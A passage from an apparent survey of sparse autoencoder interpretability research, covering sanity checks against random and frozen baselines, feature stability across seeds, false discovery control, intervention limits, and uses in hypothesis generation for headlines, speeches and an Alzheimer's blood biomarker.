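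They couldn't tell whether the autoencoder or Claude itself was responsible, since both had learned from similar text. Claude may also represent rare concepts less well. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent features tended to be better represented in a toy model with 1,000 features. A missing feature doesn't mean that the information is absent, since features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

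A larger dictionary can also split a concept into more features. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The number of features therefore doesn't show how many concepts a layer contains.

Estimates of how much a dictionary captures vary even more. One common measure compares the damage from using rebuilt activations with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. On that scale, Gao and colleagues' dictionary preserved 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's performance. But zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. They preferred to estimate the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with rebuilt activations, which was 10 per cent of what GPT-4 had needed. A good score on either measure doesn't make a dictionary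 informative, because an infinitely large one could give every possible row its own entry and rebuild each perfectly, like the list of rules that described ten mushrooms one at a time.

### Describing a vision-language model in 2026

Researchers still use this procedure, on pictures as well as text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work that uses sparse features to filter training data, search for documents and remove knowledge from models. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) applied the procedure to LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They wanted to know which features respond to pictures, which to text, and which to the same concept in both.

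They used an existing TopK dictionary with 131,072 features, of which 256 are active at a time, and analysed the first 5,000. For each feature, they found the five pictures and the five passages of text with the highest average activation. They blacked out the parts of each picture that didn't activate the feature, and marked the tokens in each passage that did. A larger model then described what the five had in common. Unlike an earlier method, theirs also gave the larger model the question and answer that went with each picture. They got descriptions of 2,893 features: 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal.

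Lanza and colleagues evaluated the visual descriptions with CLIP and ALIGN, two networks that measure how well a text fits a picture. By CLIP's measure, the right description ranked first for a feature's pictures in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for the earlier method. The earlier method produced 1,391 visual descriptions and the new one produced fewer, which makes ranking first easier and may explain some of the lead. The test also reused the five pictures from which the larger model had written each description, so it shows that a description fits the strongest examples but not whether it fits the many weaker ones. The test of the textual descriptions was fairer, because a language model judged whether each applied to randomly chosen sentences. The reported scores were about 0.8, similar to those for dictionaries trained on text-only models.

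The count of 132 multimodal features is the least certain. Only 249 features had both a visual and a textual description, and the researchers called a feature multimodal if its two descriptions had a similarity above 0.8 under both CLIP and ALIGN. A threshold of 0.7 would give 223 multimodal features, and a threshold of 0.9 would give 23.

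## From 2025: testing whether sparse features are real

Until 2024, the evidence that sparse features were meaningful consisted mainly of accurate reconstructions, good descriptions and interventions with striking effects. From 2025, several groups tested whether a dictionary could do well on such measures even if its features were not meaningful. A feature might depend on the random numbers used to start training, reflect a pattern in the text that any network would preserve, or seem meaningful by chance among thousands of comparisons. Ruling out one of these explanations does little to rule out the others, so the researchers needed several kinds of test.

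### Planting features and looking for them

Nobody knows which features a real network has, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of only 100 columns and made each row by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 entries and about 20 active at a time, to match the number of true features and how many were active in each row. The four types were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the strongest entries across a whole batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

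When every planted feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.)

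In a more realistic version, some features occurred in about one input in 16 and others in only one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Missing a very rare feature adds almost nothing to the total reconstruction error, so training to minimize that error does little to recover it.

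The three-feature example of superposition shows how a dictionary can rebuild activations from the wrong directions. The directions A, B and C were 120 degrees apart and added up to zero. A dictionary containing the opposite directions, −A, −B and −C, can produce A by adding −B and −C. It rebuilds every row perfectly, but none of its entries has a cosine above 0.5 with any of the real features. Only the sparsity requirement penalizes this dictionary, because it needs two entries to describe A instead of one. With 3,200 directions in 100 columns, there are far more wrong combinations, and the results suggest that some of them satisfy the sparsity limit well enough.

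How much a dictionary recovers depends heavily on the artificial data. In *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues planted between 3,072 and 12,288 directions in 768 columns, with about 60 active per row. When all features were equally common, the average cosine between the planted directions and their matches in a TopK dictionary was 0.98 for the smallest set but 0.23 for a set of about 9,000. TopK failed here with 12 directions per column, although it had succeeded with 32 in Korznikov's experiment. The two experiments differ in the number of columns, the number of active features and the training data, and nobody knows which is closer to a real network. The figure of 7 to 9 per cent therefore shows that explained variance can't establish whether a dictionary has recovered the true features, but it doesn't estimate how many of a language model's features a dictionary finds.

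### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used three null baselines, in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the directions are random and never change, so training can adjust only when each entry switches on.
- In the *frozen encoder*, each entry responds to a random combination of columns. Training can adjust its threshold and its direction in the decoder, but not the combination.
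- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and scored them on standard benchmarks. One benchmark picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well a classifier does with that feature alone. Guessing would score 0.5. Another tests causal editing. It transfers feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone. For a middle layer of Gemma, with BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 entries, the results were:

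| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the interpretability test, a language model predicted from each feature's description which passages would activate that feature. Its predictions were 90 per cent accurate for the trained dictionary and 87 per cent accurate for the best baseline, the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7. A good description therefore seems to depend more on learning when a feature activates than on learning its direction.

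Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained dictionaries, but "come close" would be fairer. They report 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline reached all three scores. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20, even though each comparison had only three training runs per dictionary and so could easily miss a real difference.

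It is still a problem for the benchmarks if random dictionaries score close to trained ones. On the probing test in the table, a dictionary of entirely random directions kept 87 per cent of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. Some of the editing results also provide little evidence about either kind of dictionary. For the later Gemma layer and for Llama, the trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53, but an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at one half of the task and succeed completely at the other.

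The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 entries being able to reach the exact direction of a given feature is below one in 10³¹⁵. But an entry doesn't need to point exactly at a feature to be useful. If r is its starting direction and f is any direction at right angles to r, the entry

0.8r + 0.6f

still has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, and its cosine with f is 0.6. Gemma's activations have 2,304 columns, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The entry can therefore lean strongly towards almost any feature, and its encoder is free to learn exactly when to switch it on.

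Tighter limits reduce this freedom without changing the scores much. With a required cosine of 0.95, an entry can lean towards a feature by only about 0.31. The probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Learned directions therefore account for little of the soft-frozen decoder's performance on these two tests. However, the frozen decoder is the right baseline for truly random directions, and its editing score was clearly below the trained dictionary's.

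The benchmarks themselves can be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same dictionary repeatedly with different random seeds. For probing with one feature, two single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap of 0.03 between the trained and frozen decoders is about that size, but the comparison is rough because the gap comes from averages over three trained dictionaries. On two other benchmarks, a dictionary's score could fall the longer it trained. When Chanin compared four similar designs, the top-scoring design on several benchmarks was different for each of three training seeds. The most reliable benchmark he tested was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

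These findings support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion, which is narrower than a reader might infer from their headline numbers. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs. A new design that clearly beat all three baselines would be better evidence that training had found something.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Korznikov's baselines keep the trained network and randomise part of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary dictionaries on Pythia language models with random weights. In one version they replaced all the weights, in another they kept the vectors that represent each token at the input and output, and in a third they used the model as it was before its first training step.

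Each feature was scored by how well a language model could use its description to judge whether tokens in a passage were marked in the right places. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance. The random networks could thus produce describable features without having learned anything, but only if each token's input vector stayed the same.

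A random network passes on the identity of the current token in scrambled form, much as an untrained NETtalk might have passed on similarities in spelling. A dictionary can recover single-token features from this, like those Bricken and colleagues found after shuffling a model's weights, and simple descriptions of these features will be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while in random models most stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

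Training therefore changes which features a dictionary finds, but an average interpretability score can hide the change because simple features are easy to describe. A feature that responds to many words with a shared meaning is better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single word, even if both have perfect descriptions.

### Training the same dictionary twice

If a dictionary lists a network's real features, training the dictionary again from a different random start should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. Because the numbering of entries is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that matches the entries of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching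 by decoder vectors both paired it with the same entry, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features. Two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training increased the fraction. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction than TopK ones, although TopK had recovered Korznikov's planted features best.

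The unshared features were harder to describe on average, but some had excellent descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the second dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single dictionary therefore misses some features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features that the network uses.

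The shared features matter as much as the missing ones. In the 768 columns of Pythia 160M, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so thousands of matches above 0.7 can't be luck. The soft-frozen dictionaries would almost certainly fail this test. If entries in two of them moved as far as they could towards the same feature from unrelated starting points, their cosine with each other would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Repeating the training can therefore reveal a difference that barely shows in the interpretability and editing scores. But it can't show that a feature comes from what the network learned, since dictionaries trained on the same text may agree because of regularities in the text.

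In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each feature of one dictionary in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The dictionaries were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, and the matching rule was more lenient because it considered only the decoder and let several features share a partner.

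They then removed features from the reconstruction, taking out four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair, because unstable features are active less than half as often. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones, whereas "phrase" was much more common in the descriptions of stable features.

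Unstable features may still together span a stable region of activation space. For example, one dictionary might describe a three-dimensional region with features along its three axes. Another could use the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to each other and span the same region. The best match between the two sets has a cosine of 0.67, so all three features would count as missing at a cut-off of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this on a larger scale. The unstable features from one run together spanned nearly the same region as those from another. However, the region had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance.

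They also pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features.

Choi and colleagues tried to prevent the disagreement. An SAE's encoder estimates all the feature strengths for an input in a single step, and the estimates can be poor even if the feature directions are right. In one of their tests with planted features, the directions were nearly perfect (an average cosine of 0.98), but the estimated strengths had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. When they kept the directions and searched for the best strengths for each input separately, the correlation rose to 0.98. The search barely helped when the directions were wrong.

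Their method, ConSDL, therefore returns to the older sparse coding and has no encoder. For each input, it repeats three steps:

1. It searches for the strengths that give the best reconstruction under an L1 penalty.
2. It keeps the entries that this search selected and estimates their strengths again without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage that the penalty causes.
3. It updates the directions, with an extra penalty if two entries that are active together point in very similar directions.

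ConSDL recovered the planted features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. These settings suit it well because every row is a sparse sum of fixed directions. On real activations from two image networks and two small language models, the average cosine between matched entries from different runs was 0.84, which is 17.6 per cent above the average of six types of SAE but only 1.9 per cent above the best of them. The gain in the strengths was larger, at 13.3 per cent over the best alternative. ConSDL did about as well as the other methods at probing. It also takes longer to train, and Choi and colleagues haven't shown that it works for models with billions of parameters.

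Agreement between runs is necessary for finding the true features because, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, runs that disagree can't all be close to the truth. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, the settings where runs agreed more were also those where they recovered the planted directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. But agreement isn't sufficient. Principal component analysis gives the same components every time, apart from their signs, and these are often much harder to interpret than sparse features.

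### Splitting and absorption

Even if repeated training always produced the same features, those features would still depend on the dictionary's size. In *feature splitting*, one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as when a single "San Francisco" feature of Claude 3 Sonnet became eleven. Choi and colleagues found a ConSDL feature for golden retrievers that matched six features in a dictionary four times as large, including ones for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. In L1 and TopK dictionaries, the retriever feature was almost the same at both sizes. How finely a dictionary divides a concept therefore depends on the method as well as the size, and there is no reason to prefer either the single feature or the six as the network's own units.

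*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "starts with the letter L" and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the sparsity penalty is lower when a single feature combines the two directions. Training may therefore add the L direction to the "lion" feature and leave the general L feature inactive on that word.

The general feature then means something like "starts with L, except for lion and certain other words". An analyst who looks at its strongest examples will see only words that start with L and may never discover the exceptions. If the analyst uses the feature as a detector, the detector will miss "lion", even though the network represents that word's first letter in the usual way. The pressure for sparsity causes this problem, so improving the reconstruction won't necessarily fix it.

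Absorption doesn't seem to explain why dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn different features. Earlier work had found that absorption becomes more common as fewer entries are active at a time, but Paulo and Belrose found that their dictionaries overlapped more under those conditions. They also found no absorption in their dictionaries, though they warn that the available measure may not suit the layers they studied.

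### Chance findings among thousands of features

Testing thousands of features produces false positives, just as testing thousands of neurons does. If none of the 73,728 features in one of Korznikov's Gemma dictionaries were related to a review's sentiment, about 737 would still have a p-value below 0.01 by chance. So if 1,500 features have p-values below 0.01, about half could be false positives.

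One remedy is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the accepted features. The standard method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

q × k / m

and accepts the first k features, where q is the false discovery rate that the analyst is willing to tolerate. With q = 0.1 and m = 73,728, accepting 1,000 features requires the 1,000th p-value to be at most 0.00136. If no feature had any connection, about 100 would fall below that level by chance, which is a tenth of the 1,000.

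This guarantee can fail when the tests depend on one another in certain ways, and dictionary features often overlap. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method that allows for such dependence, called *knockoffs*. It gives every feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but provides no additional information about the labels. The real feature then has to outperform its copy:

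1. Enkhbayar recorded the activations of a dictionary for Pythia-70M on 4,096 samples from movie reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and kept the 512 features with the highest average activation.
2. He generated a knockoff for each of the 512 features.
3. He trained one classifier to predict the labels from all 1,024 columns.
4. For each feature, he calculated W, the size of the classifier's weight for the feature minus the size of its weight for the knockoff.
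5. He accepted the features for which W was above a threshold.

If a feature has no connection with the labels, the classifier is as likely to prefer the knockoff as the original, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method uses the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

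With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed, so at most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or below.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a feature for legal terms could be real and have nothing to do with movie reviews. A feature can also fail the test because another one already supplies the same information. He also interprets the features with the most negative W as misleading, although the method relies on such values arising by chance. The 512 features are less than 2 per cent of the dictionary's 32,768, and selecting the most active ones excludes the rare features that a researcher might most want to discover.

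The guarantee on the false discovery rate depends on realistic knockoffs. Enkhbayar generated his from a bell curve, but sparse features are exactly zero for many or most inputs. One of his ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5 per cent of inputs. It is uncertain how well the guarantee holds for such features.

Even a perfect correction for chance wouldn't solve the problem found with the frozen decoder. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with sentiment in new reviews as well as in the sample. A knockoff test should accept these directions because they do predict the labels. The test guards against chance correlations in a sample, but it doesn't show that a direction has any special status in the network.

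### What activations can't reveal about interventions

Researchers often find a feature through its correlation with some behaviour, then amplify or remove it to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the correlation generally can't predict the effect of the intervention. For example, if two columns of activations are always equal on natural inputs, the output might equal the first column, the second or their average, and all three would fit the recorded data perfectly. But if a researcher changes only the first column, the output will change by the same amount, not at all or by half as much, respectively. No score calculated from the recorded activations and outputs can distinguish these cases, however many inputs the researcher collects.

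Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction where they never vary on natural inputs, the recorded data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In their experiments, almost all of a typical intervention's change to the activations lay outside the directions in which the recorded data varied. This was partly because they compared groups of at most 11 similar prompts, and 11 points can vary in at most 10 independent directions.

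A researcher with access to the network can get the missing information from its gradients, which TCAV also uses. Guo and colleagues removed single features from four language models and compared the effects with predictions from gradients and from a linear probe. When the output changed, predictions from gradients were right about whether it would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with only 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. The probe did worse than chance because it read only the last position in the prompt. Many of the features were active only at earlier positions, so the probe predicted no effect, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

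The effects also differed in size. For features that a correlation-based method had selected, the effect of a small change according to the gradients was typically only 3 to 5 per cent of what the probe implied. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the method's top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

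Gradients also have limits, because they describe only small changes. Predictions based on them were still fairly good when Guo and colleagues amplified a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, but at five times that amount most were badly off. To learn the effect of an intervention as large as the one that made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher has to carry it out and measure the result. Scores based on activations remain useful for choosing candidate features.

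### Simple baselines and unknown concepts

Dictionaries could still be valuable for practical tasks, whether or not their features are real. In 2025, two large studies found that simpler methods usually did better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on dictionary features with probes on the original activations. Their 113 tasks included recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a tweet is happy. They also tried conditions that might favour dictionaries, such as very little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. The dictionary features didn't outperform the original activations in any of these conditions.

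Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts in a benchmark called AxBench. Four simple methods, including a linear classifier and a prompt asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected the concepts better than a dictionary did. Prompting and further training both worked better than amplifying a feature for making a model mention a concept in a fluent and relevant answer. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority, although the company released the large Gemma Scope 2 collection later that year.

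Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply in *Position* that all these tasks begin with a known concept. If an analyst can already name the concept and collect examples of it, a classifier trained on those examples will do well. A dictionary's reconstruction can't contain more information about the input than the original activations, and companies train chatbots specifically to follow prompts. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are most useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example to learn what makes people click on a headline. The "unknown" concept can be a familiar one such as surprise, because a researcher may not know in advance that it predicts clicks.

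This explains the 2025 defeats well. Unlike a probe, a list of described features can suggest a concept. Fayyad and colleagues drew this distinction between verification and discovery in 1996.

However, the reply doesn't address the null baselines. A soft-frozen dictionary also provides thousands of features without needing a concept in advance, and their descriptions predict activations almost as well as descriptions of trained features do. If both kinds of dictionary led to the same number of hypotheses that held up on new data, learning the directions freely would add little to discovery. An experiment could compare a trained dictionary, a frozen one and one trained on a random network, using the same question, data and confirmation test for each. A poor result for the trained dictionary would matter less to someone studying headlines than to someone studying the network, because new headlines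 can confirm a hypothesis wherever it came from.

The results on planted features and random seeds are a more serious problem for discovery than for tasks with known concepts, because people can't notice that a dictionary lacks a concept they don't know to look for. Pooling several dictionaries, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, could recover features that a single run happens to miss, but not rare features that every run misses.

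## From 2025: using activations to learn about the world

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are best at finding unknown concepts, a claim that can be tested on questions unrelated to neural networks. Since 2025, researchers have used activations to study what makes people click on headlines, how Alzheimer's disease shows up in blood, how cells and proteins work, and how to play chess.

Their results fall into three categories. A *rediscovery* matches something people already knew. A *hypothesis* is a new claim that the activations suggested but that nobody has properly checked on other data. A *confirmed finding* is a new claim that has held up on independent data. Rosenberg's observation about English spelling falls between a hypothesis and a confirmed finding, because he checked it in the same dictionary that had supplied NETtalk's training words.

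It also matters whether someone could have reached the same result by analysing the original data without a network. If so, the activations may have saved time, but they weren't necessary.

### Hypotheses about text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, presented a method called HypotheSAEs for finding out what predicts an outcome, such as clicks, from a collection of texts. It works on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language network produces to represent whole texts. The method has three steps:

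1. Convert each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and train a small TopK dictionary, with about 1,000 entries, on the embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the strengths of the features. An L1 penalty pushes the regression's weights towards zero, and the program adjusts the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
3. For each of the 20, show GPT-4o ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this to get three candidate descriptions, and keep the one that best separates 100 other strong examples from 100 weak ones.

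Each description gives a hypothesis, for example that headlines that mention surprise get more clicks. To test the hypotheses, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reads texts not used in the earlier steps and marks whether each description applies to each text. A new regression on these marks then tests which of the 20 descriptions predict the outcome. A hypothesis counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, the usual 0.05 divided by 20.

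This last test doesn't use the dictionary, so the doubts about random dictionaries and unstable features matter less here than in a study of the network itself.

The test is also necessary because a feature can predict clicks even when its description doesn't. Movva and colleagues measure predictiveness by the *separation score*, the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. They prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, the scores of a feature and its description can differ by at most

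(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the feature and without the concept).

Precision is how often the feature is active when the description applies, and recall is how often the description applies when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 10 per cent of texts and has a separation score of 0.30. If its description has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, the bound is 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22, so the description's own score is at least 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08. If the feature's score were 0.16, the bound would not guarantee that the same description scores above zero.

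### Headlines and speeches

The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that wrote several headlines for the same article and showed visitors one at random. The task was to predict which of two headlines got the higher click rate. Movva and colleagues used 8,800 pairs for training and kept back 4,400 for the final test, in which 15 of the 20 hypotheses were significant. These are seven of them:

| The headline… | Separation score |
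|---|---|
| mentions photography or images | +0.26 |
| mentions situations that cause discomfort or embarrassment | +0.16 |
| refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 |
| focuses on a woman and her personal journey | +0.14 |
| asks the reader a question | −0.12 |
| mentions environmental issues | −0.15 |
| mentions efforts that help a community | −0.16 |

Each hypothesis predicts little on its own. Movva and colleagues report an AUC for each one, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen winning headline above a losing one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the 15 hypotheses scored between 0.51 and 0.58. The hypothesis about photography has the largest separation score but an AUC of only 0.51, which implies that it applies to just a few per cent of headlines. All 20 hypotheses together reached an AUC of 0.69.

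Some of these results rediscover earlier findings in more detail. Previous research on the same headlines had found that negative words increase clicks and positive words reduce them. But all 15 hypotheses remained significant when Movva and colleagues controlled for five hypotheses from a previous study, and adding the 15 to those five raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70. The new hypotheses are confirmed for Upworthy's headlines, but the held-out headlines came from the same website, so the results may not apply to a newspaper. Upworthy also randomised the headlines but not the concepts in them. Headlines that mention surprise may differ from others in ways that none of the hypotheses captures, so adding surprise to a headline might not bring in more readers.

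The task was to predict the speaker's party from speeches given in the United States Congress from 2005 to 2007. Economists had published a list of 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats. Predictions based on counts of these phrases had an AUC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant in the held-out speeches. Adding those to the phrase counts raised the AUC to 0.74. Twenty-eight of them still helped to predict the party after controlling for the phrases.

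The hypotheses were also easier to understand than the phrases. The list links "oil companies" to Democrats but doesn't show whether Democrats praised or attacked them. The corresponding hypothesis is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". This is a rediscovery, since few people who follow American politics would find it surprising. However, the method had no information about what the parties stood for.

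Researchers could have found any of these patterns by reading the texts, but the practical question is whether another automatic method would have found as many. Movva and colleagues compared three, each producing 20 hypotheses per task, and added restaurant reviews as a third task:

| Method | Significant: headlines | Significant: speeches | Significant: reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 |
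| Grouping the embeddings by topic (BERTopic) | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Labelling neurons trained to predict the outcome (NLParam) | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Asking a language model for hypotheses (HypoGeniC) | 3 | 5 | 12 |

On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with 15 hours and about $70 for NLParam. In a test with a known answer, the task was to recover the five topics used to label a set of Wikipedia articles. HypotheSAEs identified two exactly and described the other three slightly too narrowly or too broadly. These comparisons are good evidence for using sparse features over clusters and ordinary neurons, but none of the three alternatives is a dictionary with random directions.

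A pattern can also hold on new data for an uninteresting reason. If one party holds more seats in farming states, its members will talk more about crops, whatever they believe. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by changing the second step. Its regression selects features that predict the outcome after accounting for variables the researcher names, such as the speaker's state, though the researcher still has to think of the right ones.

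### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The best-known medical case is a claim about a new kind of blood test, which Goodfire and its partner, Prima Mente, described in January 2026 in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Goodfire develops tools for interpreting networks, and Prima Mente built the network they studied. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

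Dying cells release short pieces of their DNA into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. When the cell dies, the DNA often breaks between the spools, and a common fragment length is 167 base pairs, enough to cover one spool and the stretch linking it to the next. Fragments also carry methyl groups, chemical tags whose pattern depends on the type of cell. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a network with seven billion parameters, on both the DNA sequence and the tags. The company then trained a classifier on the network's activations to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people at Oxford University, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

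Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer. They predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. The probes didn't show which of these properties the classifier used, so Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

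The network reads each fragment from one end to the other, so it is unsurprising that the activations contain the length. Even an untrained network might preserve it. The gradients are more important evidence because they link length to the diagnosis. Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate, as earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on it.

The team then built a simple classifier that doesn't use Pleiades. For each of 354 regions of the genome, they calculated seven measurements of fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments too short to cover a whole spool. To reduce differences between laboratories, they replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions. If handling a sample makes all its fragments 5 per cent longer, the ranks stay the same.

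This gave 2,478 candidate measurements for only 81 people. The team resampled them 100 times and kept the 11 measurements that the procedure selected in at least 90 of the samples. This makes the selection more stable, but it doesn't protect against chance patterns, because a measurement that happens to differ between patients and healthy people in this group will also differ in most resamples of the group.

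The real test was therefore a separate group of 25 people from a study called OPTIMA. The table gives the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person:

| Measurements used | AUC for the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
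| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but its interval runs from almost useless to excellent performance. The intervals for the three kinds of measurement overlap widely, so the claim that length generalises better than methylation is much less certain than the scores suggest. The second group differed in age and method of diagnosis, but it came from OPTIMA, which is also an Oxford project, so the result has yet to be tested far from Oxford.

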